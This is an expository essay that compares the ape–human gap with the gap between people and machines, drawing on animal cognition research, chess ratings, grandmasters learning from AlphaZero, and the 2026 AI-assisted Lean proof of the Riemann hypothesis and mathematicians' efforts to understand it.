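Their best evidence is that animals can pass some tests of reasoning without reasoning as people do. In one experiment they cite, two baboons and two people saw a set of pictures that were either all the same or all different, and had to choose another set of the same type. Both species learned to do this with 16 pictures. When the first set contained only two pictures, the people did as well as before, but the baboons did no better than chance whenever the two pictures were different.

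Penn and colleagues suggest that the baboons were judging how much variety they saw. One measure of variety is entropy, which is log₂(n) bits for n different pictures, or 4 bits for 16 pictures and 1 bit for two. It is 0 bits for any number of identical pictures. A baboon that relies on variety can easily tell 4 bits from 0 but may confuse 1 bit with 0. The people seem to have used the idea of sameness, so the number of pictures made no difference to them.

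Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that chimpanzees who have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can pass harder tests of this kind, that crows pass some of them, and that young children often fail. Penn and colleagues would want to know whether the animals had used another shortcut. A decisive test is difficult to design because problems about more complex relations usually contain more items too. An ape that failed such a test might lack an ability that only humans have, or might just have been unable to keep track of all the items.

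Penn's account is the closest to Deutsch's, because explanations in Deutsch's sense usually involve things that nobody can see directly, such as atoms or beliefs. Patel asked Deutsch whether a cat that opens a door by jumping on the handle has a limited form of creativity. Deutsch thought it did not. He said that a wolf can chase a rabbit through a forest it has never seen, but it does so by following an extremely sophisticated inherited program, and another wolf with the same program would do the same. People sitting around a campfire and telling a story about the wolf, he said, need a much less sophisticated program but also need creativity.

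### Knowledge that builds up over generations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks both of these accounts overstate the role of individuals. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes his view that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) quotes his remark that we stand "on the shoulders of a very large pyramid of hobbits". *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) contrasts the information-sharing explanation with those based on innate brainpower or raw computing capacity.

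Henrich and his colleagues describe a group that lost part of its accumulated knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older, more knowledgeable Inuit in a remote part of north-west Greenland. The survivors were as intelligent as their parents, but they no longer knew how to make kayaks, bows or fish spears and could not reinvent them. They did without them until other Inuit arrived about 40 years later.

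Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes that grow up in a human culture do not acquire it. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and after six years she could say about four words. An ape's throat is badly suited to speech, so keyboards and sign language are fairer tests, but apes have made little progress with those either. Human children have something that lets them absorb a culture, whether it is capacity, a special ability or just an inclination to watch people.

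Marks made about 40,000 years ago suggest that people already had minds much like ours. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analyses sequences of these marks, made by some of the first hunter-gatherers in central Europe. Judging by their entropy, the sequences could have carried about as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of Mesopotamian writing from about 5,000 years ago. Entropy gives only an upper limit on how much the marks could have meant.

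If so, humans got from carved marks to quantum mechanics without any increase in brainpower. This is good evidence for Deutsch's view of range. It also shows that minds with equal range can differ greatly in what they can do in practice, because the hunter-gatherers, like apes, could not do quantum mechanics. Unlike an ape, though, a baby from 40,000 years ago could presumably learn it if brought up today.

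### Neuron counts and the rewired ape

Neuron counts roughly indicate how much hardware each species has. The whole-brain figures come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* and *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. The figures for the cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in most complex thought, come from *The uniqueness of the human brain* and *The elephant brain in numbers*.

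| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 8 billion |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 1–3 billion |
| African elephant | about 250 billion | 5.6 billion |

Elephants have the most neurons overall, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, but humans have the most in the cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain still follows the same rules of proportion as other primate brains. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as that of other great apes but the same layers.

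At first sight this favours Cantlon and Piantadosi, since evolution seems mainly to have made an ape's brain bigger. But the number of neurons alone explains little. A chimpanzee has over four times as many as a macaque, while a person has only three times as many as a chimpanzee. The step from monkey to ape was therefore larger in proportion, yet it did not lead to language or science. People also differ from one another. In each of three studies, the person with the most cortical neurons had about twice as many as the person with the fewest, or more. Part of that may be measurement error, but if doubling the number were enough to turn an ape's mind into a human one, we would expect a similar gulf between some pairs of people. (Cantlon and Piantadosi make no claim about differences within a species, which may have other causes.)

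There is some evidence for Deutsch's guess that a suitably rewired ape brain could run a human mind. In 2019 the neuroscientist Dorit Kliemann and colleagues studied six adults who had had one hemisphere of the brain removed in childhood to treat epilepsy. Their language was intact, though they would have had only about 8 billion cortical neurons left, roughly as many as a chimpanzee. These six had recovered unusually well, and many people who have the operation are left with serious disabilities. But their cases show that a human mind can work with about half the usual cortex if the remaining half is organised in the right way.

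This makes it doubtful that apes lack language simply because their brains are too small. A larger brain may still have allowed the right organisation to evolve, or may allow a child to acquire it by learning. Deutsch himself says a human mind in an ape's brain would have deficient hardware, so he does not expect it to work as well as ours.

### One threshold or several

If greater capacity produced the ape–human gap, a machine with much more capacity than a person might be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. This inference also assumes that further increases would bring similar gains and that people could not make up the difference with tools.

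The ABAB example gives it some support. To notice that a block of k symbols has occurred twice in a row, a mind must hold 2k symbols at once. With room for four symbols it can notice a repeated block of two, and with room for 20, a block of ten. However much room a mind has, more would let it notice longer repeated blocks. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend.

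Alternatively, greater capacity may have taken humans past a single threshold. Past it, a mind that can name complicated ideas, write things down and learn from others could eventually reach any explanation. More capacity would make it faster but wouldn't add to the explanations it could reach. For example, someone who writes down the 20 symbols can find the repeated block by comparing a few at a time. Computers have a similar threshold, since a machine with 15 states and enough tape can run any program.

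The one-threshold inference also assumes that such a threshold exists, that humans are completely over it, that there isn't another one higher up, and that writing things down is as good as holding them in mind. The academics in Halford's study could not grasp a five-way interaction even with the graph in front of them, which suggests that the last assumption does not always hold. Even if all the assumptions are true, they limit only how far a machine's range could exceed ours, not how much faster it could be.

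The fossil record might help to decide between the two. Suddendorf (2008), replying to Penn and colleagues, argues that the gap looks so sharp only because all our closest relatives are extinct. One of them, *Homo erectus*, looks like an intermediate stage, because it made stone hand axes, which no wild ape does, but kept much the same design for about a million years. Read and colleagues also find that stone tools became more complex as working memory grew during human evolution. A defender of the single threshold can answer that *Homo erectus* had not yet reached it.

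Apparent thresholds can also be misleading. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that neural networks get steadily better at some tasks as they grow but seem to acquire other abilities suddenly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) showed that many of these jumps vanish if researchers give credit for partly correct answers. When a long task allows no mistakes, a steady fall in the error rate can look like a sudden leap. An ape's failure at language could similarly result from many small weaknesses.

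The idea of a single threshold fits the last 40,000 years well, because people have learned vastly more without any obvious change in their brains. But this is evidence only about minds with human capacity. Nobody has yet observed a mind with ten times the working memory, so we can't tell from this record whether more capacity would make anything new possible.

### Four tests for a gap as large as the ape–human gap

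We can still ask whether two minds are as far apart as apes and humans without knowing what caused the gap. There are at least four ways to measure the distance:

| Test | What it compares | Result for apes and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of output | How much each produces in a working life | Apes have produced no theorems or scientific theories, so there is no finite ratio |
| Teachability within a lifetime | Whether the weaker mind can learn to do what the stronger does, given good teaching | The best-taught apes reach about the level of a small child in language |
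| Following an explanation | Whether the weaker mind can follow a finished explanation and answer new questions about it | No ape has followed a scientific explanation |
| Outcome of contests | How often the weaker mind wins | Apes cannot take part in most human contests |

People's output differs enormously when measured as a ratio. The most prolific chemist in Lotka's data published 346 times as many papers as the typical one, and most adults, like apes, have never published a chemistry paper. But many of those adults could have become chemists if they had wanted to, so a ratio of output can make the gap between two people look as large as the gap between apes and humans when the underlying difference is much smaller.

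Teachability separates people from apes much better. Nearly all children learn to talk, and most who go to school learn to read. But about 1% of people have an intellectual disability, and some of the most severely affected never learn to speak. By this test, those few are as far from other people as apes are.

It is less clear how many adults could learn quantum mechanics well enough to do research in it. Studies of learning speed suggest that slower students need several times as much practice but keep improving. Nobody has spent decades training a random group of adults in physics, so the proportion could be anywhere from a small minority to nearly all.

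Following an explanation of a theory can take far less time than discovering the theory. In 1916 Albert Einstein wrote a short book on relativity for readers who had finished secondary school. Most of them could not have discovered the theory in a thousand years, but many could follow the main argument in a few weeks.

Sometimes understanding another person's results takes much longer. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920 and left notebooks containing more than 3,000 results, mostly without proofs. The results were far beyond what his readers could have found for themselves, but Bruce Berndt and other mathematicians were able to prove nearly all of them after more than 20 years of work.

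Contests give the least consistent results because the outcome depends so much on the game. Apes cannot play chess at all, but in 2014 Christopher Martin and colleagues reported that chimpanzees came closer than people to the mathematically ideal strategy in a simple guessing game. That result does not show that chimpanzees are cleverer than people.

Apes do badly on all four tests in nearly every field that people care about. A gifted and an ordinary person may differ as much in output or contests as people and apes do, but they can usually explain things to each other. So a machine that produced a thousand times as much science as people and beat them at every game would be as far above them as they are above apes only if they were also unable to learn what it knew or follow its explanations, even with a lifetime to try.

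### From the village idiot to Einstein

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the village idiot and Einstein would be almost at the same point on a scale of all possible minds, although we imagine them at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. A machine that had reached the village idiot's level might therefore overtake Einstein soon afterwards.

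Yudkowsky bases his argument partly on genetics. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction mixes genes in every generation, so such an organ can evolve only if nearly everyone has all the necessary genes. Einstein's brain must therefore have had the same basic parts as anyone else's.

In a later podcast he compared people to cars of the same make and model, painted in slightly different colours. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* replies that human minds vary more than this suggests, because people learn from very different experiences. It also argues that human and other primate brains probably differ mainly in scale.

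In "The Range of Human Intelligence" (2015), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared people by what they can do rather than how their brains are built. It argued that on tasks people care about, the range of human performance is large compared with the range of performance below it. People with similar brains can perform differently, just as two cars of the same model will have very different top speeds if one has a faulty fuel pump.

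AI Impacts also looked at how long computers took to cross the human range. In chess, they took about half a century to get from beginner level to the level of the best players, which doesn't look like a short distance. Progress in mathematics has been much faster. In late 2021, OpenAI's best system for primary-school word problems got more than 40% of them wrong. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. But these times depend on how much money and computing power people spend, so they are a poor measure of the distance.

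Yudkowsky and AI Impacts are mostly answering different questions. Yudkowsky seems right that all people have nearly the same mental machinery, and AI Impacts seems right that people differ enormously in performance. A small improvement in machinery might therefore have large effects, which is a reason to doubt that the practical gap between people and machines will stay small. But if human performance varies that much, a machine could be well above the average person in most fields and still be within the human range.

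### Chess ratings and the missing ape

Chess allows us to put numbers on the human range. Players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which predict their results against one another. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's points to the weaker player's by ten:

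| Rating lead | Ratio of points | Stronger player's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 100,000 to 1 | 99.999% |

A chess beginner who has played a few dozen games might be rated about 800. Gukesh Dommaraju was rated 2,783 when he became world champion in December 2024, and Carlsen's peak was about 100 points higher. The best programs are rated about 3,650 on lists compiled from games between computers. The champion is therefore about 2,000 points ahead of the beginner, while the program is only about 850 points ahead of the champion.

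These figures are approximate because the formula has to link groups of players who seldom meet. Beginners almost never play world champions, and the best programs rarely play people in serious games. Chess also limits how far ahead anyone can get. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could not beat a very careful opponent every time. Still, the figures suggest that a champion is further above a beginner than the best program is above the champion.

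Much of the 2,000-point difference comes from practice, but people vary in how much practice they need. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) studied Argentine players and found that those who became masters had practised for about 11,000 hours on average. The fastest needed about 3,000 hours and the slowest about 23,600, while some other players had practised for even longer without becoming masters.

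An ape has no Elo rating, not even a very low one, because it does not understand that it is playing a game with rules. A program that chose legal moves at random would lose almost every game, but it could still earn a rating. No number of points would represent the difference between an ape and a rated player. The scale's zero is also arbitrary, since adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

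The program's lead over the champion therefore differs in kind from the champion's lead over an ape. The champion knows the rules, can see that a move has worked, and can spend years studying why. If grandmasters can learn new ideas from programs that always beat them, then teaching can partly close some gaps even when the weaker player always loses.

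## Whether people can follow mathematics and chess found by machines

No person has beaten a top chess program in a serious match for about twenty years, so chess can directly test whether people can learn from a machine that outplays them. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, suits this test well because it started with only the rules and became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, so any ideas it uses did not come from human games.

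In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach some of these to four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles.

### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search through possible continuations. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to another list, v, and that v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. To compute v · z, you multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

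To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a weaker line it had considered. They looked for a v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from the weaker one. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.) Many lists can meet these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size. Such a list tends to consist mostly of zeros, which leaves out irrelevant information. They then searched for other positions in which the same v separated good play from worse play, and these became puzzles for teaching the concept.

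The researchers rejected more than 98% of the candidate concepts as unteachable or already familiar. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in the concept's puzzles, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also dropped concepts that they could describe equally well using patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

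After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles on the surviving concepts, the earlier version did as well on new puzzles as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play training. Even a machine can need much less training to learn an idea from examples than to discover it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

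| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The published table gives the fourth grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15, but the six-point gain printed beside it fits 16.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop where a black pawn could chase it away, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The extra move lures the pawn forward and weakens the black king's defences, though it seems wasteful. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four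 puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

All four players improved, which is encouraging, but four is a very small sample. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain is statistically significant. A cruder test is less decisive. If each of the ten changes were equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about 5% of the time.

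The experiment also lacked a comparison group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. As Schut and colleagues acknowledge, the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange-looking moves, although the researchers think such experienced players would do that anyway. They made a comparison of this kind only with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much less from random positions.

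Even after the lesson, the players missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. They were also taught only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so the result shows little about the concepts that failed. Some of those were probably meaningless patterns, but others might have been good ideas that are hard to teach.

Other work suggests that strong play may depend partly on unfamiliar concepts. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50% to 65% in its deeper layers. The deeper layers might still contain those ideas in a form that the researchers' method could not detect.

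There is much more data on the board game Go. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after programs overtook people in 2016, and players tried more new moves. Some of the improvement may come from memorised openings, and the program tends to give higher ratings to moves like its own. But the improvement is consistent with the grandmasters' results, and the data cover a whole profession.

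A chess player can use an idea without being able to say why it works. Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, so a machine's proof is a harder test of whether people can follow what machines find.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. A smooth formula predicts roughly how many primes lie below any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. Under the hypothesis, every value of s at which the function equals zero has real part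 ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. It consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, and no paper explained it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

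Alpöge supplied some of the starting ideas, and the key steps took about six weeks. He said that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that parts of the argument lie outside his expertise. He presented the proof before he had mastered it, and said he would try to understand it and explain it to others.

The next day, the organisations behind Lean certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

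- Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and it means what mathematicians mean by it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted every step.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that one program went through all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results on which the theorems depend and found no errors.

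Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that these checks show that the theorem is true but do not explain why. Mathematicians could trust the checked proof but could not read it. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a very different proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians could read this one, but within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it, so it could not be trusted.

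### What it means to understand a proof

In July 2026, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, said that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain", so well that you could work out the result again from the idea (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). If someone tells him that 131 × 137 is four million, he can reject it without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers cannot be even.

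By this standard, people can fail to understand even a short argument. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, prompted the interview. It concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that use polynomials to send each point of a space to a point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two different points to the same place.

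Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three points to the same point. The polynomials have degree 7, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), so checking the example takes only patience and algebra. The mathematician Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, told Roytburg that people could confirm the counterexample was correct but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". So a proof can be hard to understand for reasons other than its length.

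In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be not only correct but also intelligible, and that mathematicians should be able to share it with one another. Such a proof gives each reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often rely on colleagues for results outside their own field, but in principle these mathematicians could check the arguments themselves.

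"In principle" serves much the same purpose here as in Deutsch's argument. In principle, a person could check the Lean code too, and almost nobody has checked every part of a very long human proof, such as the classification of finite simple groups. Whether to call the code a "proof" is partly a question of wording. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that the release gave mathematicians certainty without insight, and Deutsch's thesis requires insight.

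A readable text alongside the code does not always solve the problem. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. A reader could therefore follow the written argument without understanding the one the computer had checked.

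### Reading every line

Suppose a person reads one line of Lean every ten seconds for eight hours a day, without a day off. The original proof would take about 16 years. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released two much shorter versions of it:

| Version | Lines of code | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 17 million | about 16 years |
| Readable edition | about 300,000 | about 104 days |
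| Compact edition | about 76,000 | about 26 days |

The rewriting removed more than 99% of the code in five days, and Rubinstein and others confirmed that the compact edition proves exactly the same theorems.

*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) recounts that volunteers had already tried to shorten the original. They found that the final argument used only 6.6% of the code, while the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. Deleting everything the theorem did not use would have removed at most about 8% of the code, and the large saving came from rewriting the argument.

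Much of the original length was unnecessary. Alpöge said that he had made the code longer for fun, since he could not produce anything readable anyway. Early reports put a written version at more than 250,000 pages, but he later admitted that this figure was a joke. The real length was about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). The 16 years are therefore a poor measure of how hard the mathematics is.

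The 26-day figure is also misleading because a person could read every line without understanding the proof. Ten seconds may be enough to see what a line states, but one line of Lean can call an automatic procedure that fills in hundreds of small steps. A reader who confirmed that each line followed from earlier ones would still not know why anyone would take those steps. By the last week, they would also have forgotten most of what they read in the first, and even with the whole text in front of them, they could relate only a few parts of it at once.

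The reader would need to know the subject first. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres mentions, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Someone without that background would need years to learn it, and the last 26 days would add little to the total time.

A longer proof can be easier to follow than a shorter one. The readable edition has four times as much code as the compact one because its makers arranged it more clearly. They also added documentation, whereas only one of the original's 175,187 files contained any comments.

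Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis on how people understand programs, proposes a better measure of a proof's length in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026). It counts how much the proof adds to a library of ideas that readers already share. A proof that uses familiar concepts is short by this measure because those concepts add nothing to its length. An AI can make a proof needlessly long by repeating the same pattern many times without naming it. Letovsky's measure resembles the psychologists' idea of chunks and has the same weakness, which is that a name helps only a reader who has learned what it stands for.

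### How much of the proof people can follow

Mathematicians began to explain the proof almost immediately. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides it into 14 parts and summarises the argument in three steps.

1. Methods from modern number theory show that a certain weighted sum over primes cannot become too large. On arbitrarily late stretches of numbers, it stays below roughly the square root of x.
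2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, that sum would have to exceed this limit, so no such zero exists.
3. The zeros have a mirror symmetry about the line where the real part is ½. A zero on the left would have a partner on the right, so every zero that the hypothesis covers must lie on the line.

The second and third steps use methods that number theorists know well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which relies on theta lifts. These turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The proof chains together about √x of these lifts, or about a million when x is near a trillion.

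With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a guide for readers who know classical number theory. The first version, dated 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide explains how the hypothesis follows from the upper bound on the weighted sum. It reduces that bound to thirteen smaller hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) appeared on 2 December and gives a short derivation that builds on Alpöge's proof, Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. The derivation requires checking the weighted sum only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on), which simplifies part of the argument. But Holtz states that the paper does not derive the main arithmetic estimate.

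After twelve days, people had a clear account of why the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but no complete, readable account of why it is true. An expert could pass Buzzard's test for the second and third steps, but most experts would still have to rely on the computer for the first.

### Machine proofs that people digested sooner

Machine-made mathematics is sometimes easier for people to follow. On 20 November the mathematician Terence Tao discussed three new results by Alpöge and collaborators, all of which relied heavily on AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks them by how "digested" they were.

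The best understood result concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. It shows that a smooth flow can become infinitely violent in a finite time, and its proof was readable. The next best understood was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Its paper was technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but somebody still had to turn it into a properly written proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the least understood because it existed only in Lean.

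Experts had expected the strategy used for Navier–Stokes to work. The machine first found an approximate solution numerically, and a rigorous argument then showed that an exact solution lay close to it. Such a proof is probably much easier to follow for readers who already know the strategy, because they need to learn only what is new.

Another proof from the same month went further. It established a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and the computer scientist Andris Ambainis about polynomials of low degree whose variables are each +1 or −1. The conjecture says that if such a polynomial's value always lies between 0 and 1 and varies appreciably, the polynomial must depend noticeably on at least one of its variables. An important consequence is that, for most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary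 computer needs.

Specialists had failed for years to prove the conjecture. An AI system found a proof, and those specialists were able to follow it within weeks.

In the summer of 2026, Claude found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function with little human help. Anthropic says that the person running it mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work and reported in an August paper that more than two-thirds of the zeros are simple (not repeated) and lie on the critical line.

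The references in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) include two follow-ups. In September Youness Lamzouri gave a new proof of the same result, and in October a paper by Knausgård raised the proportion to more than 67.35%. Either author may have had help from AI, but a new proof and a stronger result are good signs that people understood the theorem, and much better signs than line-by-line checking would be.

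### The lag between discovery and understanding

The Riemann case supports both sides of the dispute about universality. Critics of Deutsch can point out that a machine and one mathematician took weeks to complete an argument that no person could fully explain when it appeared. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine had predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. People could fall far behind if such proofs kept arriving.

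Deutsch's defenders can reply that the lag was shrinking almost from the first day, whereas an ape given a physics textbook for two weeks would make no progress. Within two weeks, the code was more than 200 times shorter, and mathematicians had isolated the part they could not yet explain. Aaronson had expected that extracting the ideas would take years, and he may still be right about the hardest parts.

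Both sides have to allow for the help that people received. Claude helped write the shorter versions, and three AI systems helped with Rubinstein's guide. Deutsch would welcome this kind of augmentation. It also means that how quickly people caught up depended partly on machines that could already work with the proof. Without that help, the mathematicians would have had to start from 17 million lines, and nobody knows how long the same progress would have taken.

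Also, nobody had written the proof to be understood. Alpöge wanted code that Lean would accept, and DeepMind built AlphaZero to win games. A person who published a discovery only as computer code, with almost no comments, would baffle their colleagues too. A fairer test would be to ask a machine to explain its proof as clearly as it could and see how far experts got in a year. If they still could not say why the main estimate holds, that would be much better evidence of a large practical gap than anything from the first two weeks.

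Mathematicians may also get better at such explanations. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for their real aim, human understanding. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for what he calls motivated explanations, like the credit people used to get for new proofs. That would direct more talented people towards closing the lag.

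People may not have time to study every machine proof, even if they can understand each one. In October OpenAI released results on more than 370 problems, most of them from a single prompt. If each result took one specialist a month to digest, the batch would take about 31 specialists a year. If a similar batch came out every week, keeping up would take about 1,600 specialists. Unread proofs would pile up, and mathematicians would have to choose which ones to learn.

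### Following a discovery and making it

If a readable proof of the main estimate appears next year and students eventually learn it, people will have understood something that a machine found. That would support Deutsch's claim that people can understand any explanation, but it would not show that they are as good as machines at finding them. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and nobody knows how much longer they would have needed on their own.

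Deutsch's thesis covers both following a proof and finding one, so he could say that a person with unlimited time might have found a machine's proof. When time and other resources are limited, the ability to follow a proof shows little about the ability to find one, just as the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero would still lose to it.

Alpöge, however, chose the problem and combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, before Claude took the argument further than he could easily follow. Kakaes, in Torres's summary, contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, which mostly needed only one prompt. The Riemann case therefore compares mathematicians working alone with a mathematician and a machine working together, and it can't show what the machine would have done without him.

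Human mathematicians also posed the Riemann hypothesis, the Jacobian conjecture and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and recognised that the answers would matter. In July Buzzard told Roytburg that machines were still "abysmal" at asking questions, and that their questions were boring or had obvious answers. In the same interview he said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, a limit that lasted only a few months. If machines also learn to ask good questions, people who want to follow their work will have to learn why those questions are worth answering.
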